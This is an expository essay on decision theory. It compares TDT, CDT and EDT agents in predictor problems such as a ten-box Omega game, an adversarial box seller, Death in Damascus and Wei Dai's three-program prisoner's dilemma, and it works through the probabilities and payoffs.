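Omega might instead simulate program A many times, show it a different program's code each time, and look only at how often A took each box overall. Members then have more freedom, because A no longer has to avoid its unlucky box on any particular run. It can take whichever box is unlucky for the program shown. When that program has the same unlucky number as A, A takes that box with probability 1 − ε and each of the others with probability ε/9. Overall, A takes its own unlucky box slightly under 10% of the time and every other box slightly over 10%, so the prize is in A's unlucky box. A real player who follows the same rule wins with probability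 1 − ε/10.

Omega has to run enough simulations to notice the difference. If it shows A equal numbers of programs with each unlucky number, A's choices depart from an exactly equal count only when A is shown its own number and takes another box, which it does with probability ε. This first happens after about 10/ε runs. If Omega draws the programs at random, it needs far more runs, of order 1/ε², because chance also affects how often each number comes up. But members don't need a very small ε. At ε = 10% they still win 99% of the time.

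Rivals win every time under both variants, since they can compute A's unlucky number as easily as a member can. The scheme brings members up to the rivals' level, but only if Omega discloses whose code it simulated. If Omega pools the choices of many programs under the conditions the real players face, the 10% limit applies again.

### A bias that rivals cannot compute

The members' other option is to make the rivals do worse. They can do this with a logical coin, a mathematical fact that takes too much computation for most agents to work out.

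A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* applied the idea to the single-agent problem. The agent tries to compute the googolth digit of pi (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), and takes box 1 if the digit is even and box 2 if it is odd. If it runs out of time, it picks one of the two at random. A real agent will certainly run out of time, but a simulated agent won't if Omega has unlimited computing power and lets the simulation finish. The simulated agent then takes one of the two boxes with certainty and Omega puts the prize in the other, so members and rivals each have a 50% chance of guessing which box holds the prize.

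The commenter thought this looked like cheating, because it works only if the simulated agent has more time than the real one. Someone suggested in reply that the time limit be treated as part of the algorithm, so that Omega would simulate an agent with the same limit. The simulated agent would then also have to guess. Over many runs it would take boxes 1 and 2 equally often, and the prize would be in box 3, where members never look.

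In the collective version, the group can use the coin less ambitiously. Suppose Omega and some members have enough computing power to do a hard calculation, but rivals don't. The answer picks one of the ten boxes. The powerful members take that box slightly less often than each of the other boxes, and the remaining members randomise equally among all ten. Omega sees that the chosen box is the least popular and puts the prize there. A rival that simulates the weaker members finds ten equal probabilities, takes box 1, and wins only if the calculation picked box 1. If every box is equally likely as far as the rival can tell, it has a 10% chance of winning. The average member's chance is 10% − ε, where ε is how far the group's average probability of taking the chosen box falls below 10%.

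Similarly, a leader in a Stackelberg game can often induce the tie-break it wants with an infinitesimal change to its mixed strategy. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) explains this result and credits it to von Stengel and Zamir. The group doesn't care which box Omega uses, as long as the rivals don't know.

A bias of 0.1 percentage points costs the average member $1,000 in expected winnings and takes $900,000 from each rival. This is much cheaper than taking both boxes in Problem 1, but members who want only money for themselves still have no reason to accept the loss. If only the weaker members actually play, and they make up less than a tenth of the sample, the group does better when these members all take box 1, as described above, because they then win every time.

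The plan fails if rivals learn the answer to the calculation. A rival with as much computing power as the strongest members could work it out, and any rival could learn it from somebody else, so the group would need a new calculation for every game. A rival could also skip the calculation and look for the bias directly by simulating the powerful members, as Omega does, if it could simulate enough of them.

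### How many simulations reveal the bias

If Omega can analyse the code and derive the exact probabilities, it will find a bias of any size. If it has to count choices, it needs a large enough sample. Over *N* simulations, the frequency with which members take a given box has a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / *N*) = 0.3 / √*N*

A bias of size ε begins to be detectable when it equals the standard error, at *N* = 0.09/ε², or roughly 0.1/ε². This is about 1,000 simulations for a bias of one percentage point, 100,000 for a tenth of a point and 10 million for a hundredth.

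*$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014), a statistics paper, bears on what Omega has to do. It considers how many rolls it takes to tell a fair die from one that is off by ε on some side. For a die with a small number of sides *n*, the number of rolls is of order ln *n*/(*n*ε²), which for ten sides is 0.23/ε², up to a constant factor. A bias of a given size therefore takes fewer rolls to detect on a die with more sides.

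Omega also has to identify which box is the least popular. *On Selecting the Least Probable Multinomial Event* (Alam and Thompson, 1972) gives a procedure for this, with a table of the sample sizes needed to pick the right outcome with a chosen reliability, given the gap between the least likely outcome and the next. If there are ten boxes and the members spread the ε evenly over the nine other than the least popular, a normal approximation suggests that Omega would find the right box only a little over a third of the time with 0.1/ε² simulations. To be right 95% of the time, it would need close to 1/ε², or about a million simulations for a bias of a tenth of a percentage point.

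A mistake doesn't matter if Omega always picks the box with the lowest count, because sampling error then hides the prize from rivals even without a logical coin. The bias has to be large enough only if Omega treats counts as tied whenever chance could explain the difference. In that case, a bias that is too small has no effect, so Omega puts the prize in box 1 and the rivals win every time.

With a million simulations, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points. A bias of 0.15 points, five times as large, would be hard to dismiss as chance, and it would still leave members with a 9.85% chance. But the group may not be able to produce a bias that large. If only one member in a thousand can do the calculation, then even if those members never take the chosen box, the group's average chance of taking it falls by just 0.01 points. That is a third of the standard error, so Omega would see a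 tie. Bulinski and colleagues similarly warn that when a leader stays very close to an unstable commitment, a follower who tolerates small losses may choose the reply that hurts the leader.

An Omega that overlooks small differences also gives members a reason to stop randomising equally. A family of programs that makes up one in 10,000 of the sample could take box 1 every time, raise that box's average by only 0.009 points, and win the prize without Omega noticing. But every other small family could do the same, and if enough of them do, Omega will notice the difference and move the prize.

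The table assumes that there are ten boxes and that rivals know the members' strategy and everything Omega announces. Ties go to the lowest-numbered box unless stated otherwise.

| What Omega does | What members do | Members' chance | Rivals' chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools many members | Randomise equally | 10% | 100% |
| Pools many members, breaks ties by a secret draw | Randomise equally | 10% | 10% |
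| Pools many members, of whom at most a tenth will play and know it | Players take box 1, the rest spread over boxes 2 to 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Pools many members | Take favourite, 1 or 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Simulates one undisclosed program | Take favourite, 1 or 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Simulates one program and shows its code to it and to the player | Check for a match | 10% if the code matches, otherwise 100% | 100% |
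| Simulates one program that sees one other program's code, then reveals the simulated code | Use unlucky numbers | About 91% | 100% |
| Simulates one program that sees many other programs' codes in turn, then reveals the simulated code | Use unlucky numbers | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Pools many members and detects the bias | Avoid one box slightly, chosen by a logical coin | Just under 10% | 10% |
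| Pools many members and mistakes the bias for a tie | Avoid one box slightly, chosen by a logical coin | About 10% | 100% |

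## How predictors exploit causal decision theorists, and when randomising helps

CDT agents do well in drnickbone's problems because the predictor has studied a different agent, but they do worse when it studies them. In Newcomb's problem they only miss out on money, and a causal decision theorist can reply that the money was never available to them. That reply is harder to make when a CDT agent pays a predictor for something that is probably worthless, since it could have refused and lost nothing.

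### The adversarial offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. For now, the buyer has no coin or other source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

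If the buyer takes a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, so on average the box is worth $0.75 and the buyer loses $0.25. An EDT agent makes this calculation and declines, and so does a logical agent.

A CDT agent buys a box because it holds the prediction fixed and asks how likely each box is to be full regardless of which one it takes. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be its probabilities that the seller expected it to take B1, B2 or nothing. Each box is full unless the seller expected the buyer to take it, so B1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and B2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box looks worth at least $1.50, or $0.50 more than its price, whatever the buyer believes about the seller. Once the buyer has paid, it counts its own purchase as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is worth $0.75.

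Like Omega in the ten-box problem, the seller puts the money where the chooser is unlikely to look. But Omega gives money away, and TDT agents do badly only compared with rivals who find the prize. The adversarial offer needs no rival chooser. The seller herself takes the buyer's $0.25, so she has a reason to look for CDT agents. The buyer can also safely decline to buy, whereas nothing a TDT agent does in the ten-box problem will raise its chance of finding the money above 10%. Oesterheld and Conitzer make a similar distinction between their case and problems like Skalse's, which don't provide a general way to make a theory's followers hand over money they could have kept.

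The seller doesn't have to be very accurate. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε about which box a CDT agent will take, she can profit by putting any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other one. At 55% accuracy the upper limit is $2.22. If she uses $2.10, one box still looks worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, while she pays out $0.945 on average and keeps 5.5 cents. A CDT agent is safe only if nobody can predict it better than chance. People don't seem to be that unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played people about 2.2 million times by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program is even easier to predict, because anyone with its source code can do so perfectly.

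A causal decision theorist might object that the expected losses are themselves in dispute, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and it treats this future purchase like any other event in the world, so it expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20 instead. An agent that refused both offers would have lost nothing. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it knew that it would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the loss results from Tuesday's choice.

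A modified CDT agent could follow on Tuesday whatever plan it would have chosen on Monday. This saves the $0.20 but makes no difference to the original offer, which has only one stage. To avoid exploitation there, the buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. It would then decline both boxes in the offer but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This requires giving up the principle that a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets.

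This second change keeps the part of CDT that its defenders care about most. Neal argues that a participant in a realistic Newcomb's problem who learned exactly what connected its choice to the prediction would take both boxes, whatever the connection turned out to be, so it should take both without knowing. This argument doesn't work for buying a box from the seller. A buyer who learned that the seller had expected it to take B1 would want B2, and vice versa, so no single act is best in every case. CDT has to rely on probabilities that the buyer's own decision is about to change.

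### Death in Damascus and a coin for sale

The adversarial offer resembles Death in Damascus, a problem Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses a version with prices. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. The traveller, who values survival at $1,000, can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday, Death perfectly predicted which city the traveller would choose and decided to wait there.

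Suppose the traveller follows CDT and is 90% sure of staying. Death is then 90% likely to be in Damascus, so staying looks worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as the traveller leans towards Aleppo, Death becomes more likely to be there, and Damascus starts to look better. On the philosopher James Joyce's account, the traveller should keep revising until the two cities look equally good. This happens when the probability of staying is 50.05% and each city looks worth $499.50. Joyce would then permit either choice. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar theory, thinks that CDT settles only what the traveller should believe. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) applied a theory of deliberation designed to reconcile CDT with EDT, and found that it gave no firm answer here either.

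The traveller dies in either city, and if following CDT takes them to Aleppo, they also lose $1. A logical agent expects to die wherever it goes, so it stays in Damascus and saves the dollar.

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a coin to the story, in a case called Dicing with Death. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and a merchant will sell the traveller a coin toss to decide between the cities. Death can foresee whether the traveller will accept, but not how the coin will land. With Levinstein and Soares's figures, the toss costs $1 and gives an even chance of survival, so buying it has an expected value of $499. Choosing a city without it means certain death. EDT and logical agents buy the toss and would pay up to $500 for it.

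A CDT agent doesn't pay for the coin toss. If *d* is its probability that Death is in Damascus, going to Aleppo looks worth $1,000 × *d* and staying looks worth $1,000 × (1 − *d*). These add up to $1,000, so one of them is at least $500, which is more than the toss is worth after subtracting its price. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) sets out Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends the toss at any price above zero. The reasoning is the same as in the adversarial offer, where the agent also holds the prediction fixed when it compares its options.

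Lu nevertheless defends CDT, arguing that the story has to explain how Death can predict everything about the traveller except the coin, and that the case for tossing weakens once someone supplies an explanation. Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post called *Dicing with death*, asks what else Death can predict. A CDT agent that ends its deliberation undecided still has to go somewhere, so something other than reasoning must break the tie. To the agent, this looks like a coin toss that costs nothing. The average results, rescaled to a life worth $1,000 and a $1 coin, depend on whether Death can foresee how the tie will break:

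| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin only | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break only | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

CDT does better in two rows and worse in one. Its $500 in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because an EDT agent there is indifferent between the cities and would also average $500 if it left the choice to the same tie-break. EDT allows but doesn't require this.

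Ahmed's example is the third row, where Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends staying undecided. An undecided traveller knows that Death has foreseen the outcome, so any definite choice looks better than indecision. If the traveller settles on a city, the other city looks better. If they settle on the toss, going straight to either city looks $1 better. CDT then endorses nothing. Schwarz finds this a little awkward but not absurd. To show why, Schwarz supposes that the traveller would lose both arms by tossing. A traveller who was sure of tossing would see that going straight to Aleppo offered the same chance of survival with their arms intact.

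Schwarz also suggests giving CDT a further rule for picking the least bad decision when none is stable. Under this rule, deciding to toss would come out best, which is the answer most people want. But the rule scores each decision by how well things are likely to go for someone who has made it, and in this problem EDT gives the same scores.

### What a coin has to do

A coin would also help against the seller. A buyer who tosses a fair coin between B1 and B2 finds the $3 at least half the time, and gains $0.50 on average. But CDT allows the toss only when the boxes look equally good, and even then doesn't require it, so a CDT agent that breaks ties alphabetically would never use a coin.

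A stricter version of CDT, called ratificationism, permits only acts that still look best to an agent who knows it is going to perform them. In the adversarial offer, no definite act passes this test. A buyer who is about to take B1 would prefer B2, and one who is about to decline thinks both boxes are probably full. Tossing a fair coin passes, but the seller can change her rule and leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing passes then. She could also watch the buyer and empty the boxes if she sees a coin toss. A CDT agent would respond to this threat, unlike the first, because tossing the coin would now cause the loss. It would pick a box without tossing the coin and lose $0.25 on average, as before.

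Nozick used a similar rule in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the participant to randomise. Neal considers the rule unmotivated and compares it to penalising participants who use logarithms when deciding.

Even without such a penalty, randomising helps against a simulation only if the real agent and the simulated one each make their own coin throw. As Di Lavore and Román (2023) remark in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, throwing a coin twice is different from throwing it once and copying the result. It isn't enough for the outcome to surprise the person choosing. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. They don't know the answer until they do the sum, but a detailed simulation of them would do the same sum and get the same answer.

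Suppose that the seller runs a single simulation and puts $3 in each box that the simulated buyer doesn't take, and that the real and simulated buyers each choose B1, B2 or nothing with probability 1/3. If their choices are independent, the real buyer makes a purchase two times in three. The box it takes is empty only if the simulated buyer took the same one, which happens one time in three, so the box is worth $2 on average. The buyer therefore gains an average of $1 per purchase, or about $0.67 per offer, which is the most it can gain with any set of probabilities. If the simulation copies the buyer's random choice, every box the buyer takes is empty. It loses $1 on each purchase, so its best policy is never to buy.

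A CDT agent can accept the independent version of this policy if it thinks it might be the simulated buyer and wants the real one to have the money. If it is the real buyer, buying B1 gains $1 on average. If it is the simulated buyer, taking B1 removes $3 from a box that the real buyer takes a third of the time, which costs the real buyer $1 on average. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either, the gain and loss cancel, so it is willing to choose at random between B1, B2 and nothing.

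This escape depends on the seller using a simulation. She might instead predict with 75% accuracy by using patterns in how people like the buyer have behaved, as the rock-paper-scissors program does. The buyer would then know that it was not a simulation, and the original argument for buying a box would apply again.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, compare the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand with what CDT recommends when the agent may be simulated. They prove that, in a wide range of problems, CDT permits the best such policy, possibly among others, if the agent has suitable beliefs about who it might be. The proof requires the predictor's behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's probabilities. This condition fails in the ten-box problem, because Omega moves the prize to another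 box as soon as that box becomes slightly less popular than the rest. The proof also requires each choice to be an independent draw once everyone's probabilities are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues argue that this condition can't be relaxed.

In one of their examples, a seller tries to catch buyers randomising. She simulates the buyer four times and leaves both boxes empty unless all four simulations do the same thing. If all four take the same box, she puts $3 in the other. If all four decline, she puts $3 in one box at random. The buyer's best policy is to buy only about 4.6% of the time and, when buying, to choose one box 79% of the time and the other 21%. All four simulations then decline about 83% of the time, and a real buyer who takes a box has roughly a 41% chance of finding $3, which is worth about $1.24. The buyer now profits at the seller's expense, but only by about one cent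 per offer on average, because the buyer so rarely buys.

### Several unreliable simulations

Neal finds a similar advantage in Newcomb's problem. A predictor that can't simulate a participant perfectly might run three simulations and go by the majority. Neal considers the case in which the simulations differ only because the participant deliberately randomises. Suppose that the real participant and all three simulated ones independently take one box with probability *p*. The chance that at least two of the simulations take one box is

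*q* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

and the real participant receives $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. This is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, so the participant should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. Doing so brings in an extra 17 cents on average from the transparent box. It costs only about 8 cents, because a single simulation that takes both boxes can't change the majority, and two very rarely do so together. The participant ends up about eight cents better off than if it always took one box.

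The eight-cent gain depends on the usual amounts of money in the boxes. If the transparent box held $500,000, the best policy would be to take both boxes about 9% of the time, earning roughly $22,000 more than always taking one box.

CDT recommends the same probability. A participant who can't tell which of the four it is has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs it $1,000. It has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, and then taking one box gains the real participant $1 million only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected cost and gain are equal when *p* is about 0.99983. If *p* were higher, taking both boxes would look better, and if it were slightly lower, taking one would, so the participant has no reason to change it. EDT gives the same result. Neal uses this as part of a general defence of CDT, which he thinks gives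 the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem once someone has specified how the predictor works.

The advantage again disappears if the throws are copies of one another. The real participant would then take both boxes only when all three simulations did too, and each time it would find the opaque box empty.

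## Scoring a prisoner's dilemma between strangers with different decision theories

CDT agents lose money to a seller who can predict them, but they do well among strangers who can't tell which theory they follow. Wei Dai showed the latter in August 2009 with a game that LessWrong writers later named 2TDT-1CDT. The game involves three programs and a prisoner's dilemma, and requires no prediction.

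### Three programs, two of them drawn to play

Omega has built two programs that follow TDT and can't rewrite themselves. One is built to make paperclips and the other to make staples, so neither places any value on the other's payoff. A designer supplies a third program, and Omega shows that program's code to the two TDT programs. Omega then draws two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling either player which program it faces. The payoffs are Dai's from the opening section: 5 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and otherwise 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

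Suppose the designer submits a CDT program, which will defect. If Omega draws a TDT program, it is equally likely to face the other TDT program or the CDT one. These are the same odds as in the evenly divided population of the opening section, so the TDT program again averages 2.5 if the TDT procedure outputs "cooperate" and gets 1 if it outputs "defect". The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6 whenever it plays. If the designer had submitted a TDT program, all three would have cooperated and earned 5.

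Submitting CDT therefore raises the designer's payoff by 1 per game played and lowers each TDT program's by 2.5. A CDT designer and a TDT designer would make this calculation in the same way, because Omega passes on the submitted code, and any effect of the submission on the TDT programs is therefore an ordinary causal effect. The submission doesn't have to follow CDT, since a program that always defects would also earn 6.

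Dai offered the game as proof that TDT is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent following it would sometimes want to replace it. Dai argued that if a TDT agent had to play in person and could rewrite itself, it would become an agent that defects. Omega's programs can't rewrite themselves, so the agent's choice to rewrite itself isn't linked to any choice of theirs.

Yudkowsky had claimed reflective consistency only for fair problems, where the algorithm behind a choice doesn't affect the payoff. He replied that one could defend the claim by saying Dai's game isn't fair, because a TDT program responds to how its opponent's decision depends on its own. But in Dai's calculation, the TDT programs cooperate whichever program the designer submits, so the third program's payoff depends only on whether it cooperates or defects.

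The unrelated goals matter because an agent that cares about its opponent may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, a player that values each of its opponent's points more than a fifth as much as one of its own does better by cooperating, whatever the opponent does.

### The share at which cooperation stops paying

The same reasoning applies to a large population whose members meet at random. The payoffs are *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. A share *x* of the population follows a logical decision theory, and the rest follow CDT and defect.

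If the logical agents all cooperate, each averages *xR* + (1 − *x*)*S*. If they all defect, each gets *P*. They do better by cooperating when

*x* > (*P* − *S*) / (*R* − *S*)

which is 0.2 with Dai's payoffs. Above this threshold, logical agents average 5*x* and CDT agents average 6*x* + (1 − *x*), or 5*x* + 1. (In the three-program game, *x* is 1/2 and not 2/3, because a TDT program can't be drawn against itself.)

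The CDT agents' lead is *x*(*T* − *R*) + (1 − *x*)(*P* − *S*). With Dai's payoffs it is always 1, because defecting gains a player 1 against either kind of opponent. The two prisoner's dilemmas in the opening section also give a constant lead:

| Payoffs (*T*, *R*, *P*, *S*) | Logical agents cooperate above | CDT agents' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Dai: 6, 5, 1, 0 | 20% | 1 |
| Topper: 10, 7, 4, 1 | 50% | 3 |
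| Yudkowsky and Soares: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | 0.1% | $1,000 |

The threshold and lead in the last row are the same as in the variant of Problem 1 where Omega simulates either a TDT agent or a CDT agent. The chance *x* that the opponent is a TDT agent replaces *t*, the chance that Omega simulated one.

Logical agents could also cooperate with some probability *q*. With Dai's payoffs, each then averages 1 + *q*(5*x* − 1), so the best *q* is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Mixing can help if *T* + *S* is greater than *R* + *P*, because two logical agents who choose differently then earn more in total than the average of what a pair earns from mutual cooperation and from mutual defection. With the payoffs from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0), the threshold formula gives 1/3, but logical agents should start cooperating occasionally once *x* passes 1/4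 and should always cooperate only once it passes 1/2. At exactly 1/3, the best policy is to cooperate half the time, which earns about 1.08, compared with 1 for always cooperating or always defecting.

A logical agent may have to guess *x*. One commenter on Dai's game considered AI systems built by civilisations that know nothing of each other. The commenter argued that evolution seems unlikely to produce builders who follow TDT, so a TDT system that met an alien system would probably put *x* below the threshold and defect.

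The payoffs also create a dilemma over which theory to follow. When *x* is above 0.2, any single agent would earn 1 more per game as a CDT agent. But if all agents are logical agents, each earns 5, the payoff for mutual cooperation, whereas if all are CDT agents, each earns 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

### How defectors spread

In evolutionary versions of the dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes, players that score higher reproduce faster. Suppose that each type's numbers grow in proportion to its earnings. The logical agents' share in the next generation is then

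5*x*² / (4*x* + 1)

where 4*x* + 1 is the average payoff in the whole population. While CDT agents are rare, they earn about 6 to the logical agents' 5, so their share grows by about 20% per generation. If they start at 1%, the population changes as follows:

| Generation | Logical agents' share | Logical agents earn | CDT agents earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 4.95 | 5.95 |
| 10 | 94% | 4.69 | 5.69 |
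| 20 | 64% | 3.21 | 4.21 |
| 25 | 24% | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| 26 | 14% | 1 | 1 |

By generation 26 the logical agents' share has dropped below the threshold, so they defect too. Everyone earns 1 from then on, and the shares stop changing. If the population changed in smaller steps, the decline would stop at 20%. If chance later lifted the logical agents' share above the threshold, they would resume cooperating and their share would fall again.

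The CDT agents are now far worse off than the first CDT agents were. Each did better than the logical agents around it, but their success eliminated the cooperators it depended on.

By contrast, a few logical agents in a CDT population are below the threshold, so they defect and earn what everyone else earns. They have no advantage that would help them spread unless they can recognise each other or meet more often than they would by chance.

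Logical agents could prevent the decline by defecting from the start. At 99%, this would lower each one's payoff by 3.95 per game to remove a lead of 1. Over the 26 generations before the threshold, a typical logical agent averages about 4.0 per game if they cooperate, compared with 1 if they defect throughout. An agent that wants a high payoff for itself should therefore cooperate even if it foresees the whole decline.

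The answer can change if the agents care about their group's total earnings over a long time. In a population of constant size, always defecting keeps the logical agents at 99% of the population forever, each earning 1, while cooperating leaves them at 14%. If every generation counts equally, their total from defecting overtakes their total from cooperating after about a hundred generations. But agents with this aim would have different payoffs from those in the table, as would the TDT agents who might take both boxes in Problem 1 to hold their rivals back.

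### Cardboard marked "defect"

Yudkowsky compared Dai's game to a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent has some chance of facing a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If the cardboard is rare enough, TDT agents may keep cooperating. The cardboard will then score higher than they do, but this doesn't make it more rational.

He was wary of the comparison because cardboard marked "take only box B" would also outscore a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, and he counted that result against CDT. He asked who had written on the cardboard and why. If nobody chose the marking, the cardboard can't adapt when the problem changes. If a designer wrote "D" because TDT programs were likely to cooperate, the designer was reasoning about how those programs would respond, and the programs could take that reasoning into account.

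Dai answered that a CDT agent need not keep its weaknesses. If it expected to face Newcomb's problem, it would rewrite itself beforehand as a program that takes one box, and that program could still defect against strangers. In a related example, Omega asks each of two people to design an AI that will face several problems alone, including Newcomb's, and then play one prisoner's dilemma against the other person's AI. Neither AI can see the other's code. Dai thought that if the two people would themselves defect against each other, each should want an AI that takes one box and then defects.

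Dai sketched a general rule that such an AI should do whatever its creator would have put in a complete table of responses when building it. A CDT creator would include one-boxing if the predictor hadn't yet made its prediction, because the program's design would then cause the prediction. The creator would also include defection against strangers. Dai argued that if nobody could tell such an AI from a TDT one before the prisoner's dilemma, it would never do worse than a TDT agent in the same world, although a world full of these AIs would do worse than one full of TDT agents.

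Yudkowsky didn't see why anyone would want the two AIs to defect when they could both cooperate. Dai didn't want mutual defection either, but thought it inevitable if the AIs couldn't prove what code they were running. The disagreement is partly about whether the human designers' choices are linked. If they are, each designer should build a cooperator; otherwise, each gains by building a defector.

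The same goes for the original game. Yudkowsky asked how two TDT programs came to be there, other than by Omega's decree, if it is always sensible to submit a CDT program. Three designers who reason alike would all submit the same program, and each would get 1 if it was CDT or 5 if it was TDT. A single designer can gain by submitting CDT only because Omega has fixed the other two programs.

### Deterrence

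The TDT programs see the third program's code before they play, so they could adopt a policy of defecting whenever it follows CDT. Yudkowsky suggested that this might give the designer a reason to submit TDT instead. The table gives the submitted program's payoff first and a TDT program's average second:

| | TDT programs always cooperate | TDT programs defect if they see a CDT program |
|---|---|---|
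| Designer submits CDT | 6 / 2.5 | 1 / 1 |
| Designer submits TDT | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

If the designer is sure that the TDT programs will carry out the threat, it submits TDT, and they never have to carry it out. If the TDT programs are sure that the designer will submit CDT regardless, they do better to cooperate and get 2.5. Dai pointed out that both outcomes are equilibria, and TDT as it stood gave no way to choose between them. Economists study the same structure in markets where an established firm threatens a price war against anyone who enters.

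Dai tried to remove the threat by changing the rules. In one version, Omega writes the TDT programs after the designer has finished, builds the submitted code into their beliefs as a given, and doesn't tell them that a designer exists. Yudkowsky replied that the programs might still infer that there was a designer, and treat submitting a CDT program as a decision to defect. Dai conceded that fixing the programs' beliefs made the example less convincing.

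In another version, the TDT programs read the player's code and move first, and the player sees the move before choosing. A CDT player will defect whatever it sees. Dai argued that a TDT player would want to rewrite itself as a CDT agent before the game. Yudkowsky saw no need for this, since any reason for a TDT agent to become a CDT agent should also be a reason for it simply to defect. But the opponents read the player's code, and they can't tell a player that has rewritten itself from one that followed CDT all along.

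Vladimir Nesov, another participant, thought the disguise would become less effective as more agents tried it, because an opponent that finds CDT code can infer that it may well be the product of such a plot.

How well deterrence works depends on how many CDT programs come from designers who can be deterred. In the original game, suppose a fraction *c* of designers will submit CDT whatever happens, and the others will submit TDT if they face the threat and CDT if they don't. TDT programs that carry out the threat average *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 5, or 5 − 4*c*. Programs that always cooperate average 2.5, so the threat is worth making only if *c* is below 62.5%. Dai similarly said of the disguised players that a threat to punish CDT code isn't very credible if everyone knows that Omega mostly picks agents who have always followed CDT.

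### Who moves first when nobody sees a move

Each side in the deterrence game would like the other to treat its choice as settled. A TDT program can adopt a policy about submissions that a designer takes into account, even if Omega builds the program later, so the order in which they act doesn't determine which side gets its way. Yudkowsky called this the problem of who acts first in "timeless" negotiations, and considered it the main gap the game exposed in his theory.

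Dai proposed that the logical order of moves depends on who can simulate whom. If agent A can work out what B will do, but B can't do the same for A, then B moves logically first. B can choose knowing that A will respond to its choice, while A has to take B's choice as given.

This seems to penalise the more capable agent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees this and responds sensibly. Yudkowsky thought a rational agent should never be worse off for having more computing power, since it can always use less. He doubted any fixed order was the solution, because both players would want to move first. Other participants pointed out that moving second is sometimes better, as in rock-paper-scissors, in war, or when a buyer and seller each want the other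 to name a price.

In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the LessWrong writer cousin_it (2010) described what became known as the stupid winner paradox. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total $10 or less, each player gets what it wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligences would presumably ask for $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can ask for $9, knowing that the superintelligence will predict this and settle for $1. In a later reply on the same page, Dai stressed that the human, unlike a rock that happens to have "$9" written on it, has worked out that the opponent will discover the demand, take it as given and make the best reply.

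An agent could escape this by choosing its policy as if it hadn't yet worked out what its opponent would do. An updateless agent already sets aside its observations when it chooses a policy. Here it would also set aside the results of its own calculations. Dai called the idea seemingly obvious but said nobody knew how to do it without causing other problems.

Extra computing power may also destroy cooperation between agents whose choices would otherwise be linked. Dai imagined two similar agents playing the prisoner's dilemma in turn, with the second able to simulate the first exactly. After running the simulation, the second agent knows the first's move and has no remaining uncertainty about it that its own choice could affect, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. Nesov objected that the second agent had no reason to provoke mutual defection and could reason about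 the first agent's program in general terms instead of running it. But in Dai's formulation of UDT, the agent didn't control how its mathematical reasoning worked, so it couldn't decide not to run the simulation.

Yudkowsky suggested that an agent should respond to offers it wants others to make and ignore most threats, because giving in to threats encourages more of them. On this view, the TDT programs needn't treat a CDT submission as fixed, since its designer chose it hoping they would. But the designer could equally decide in advance to ignore the TDT programs' policy of punishment, and if neither side gives in, everyone gets 1.

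### Small groups that are not linked to the rest

An agent that follows a logical theory can still profit by defecting if few other agents' choices are linked to its own. Suppose that a group with share *s* of the population makes linked choices, and that a further share *m* will cooperate whatever the group does. If the group cooperates, its members average 5(*s* + *m*). If it defects, they average 6*m* + (1 − *m*), or 5*m* + 1. Cooperating is better when *s* is more than 0.2, whatever the value of *m*.

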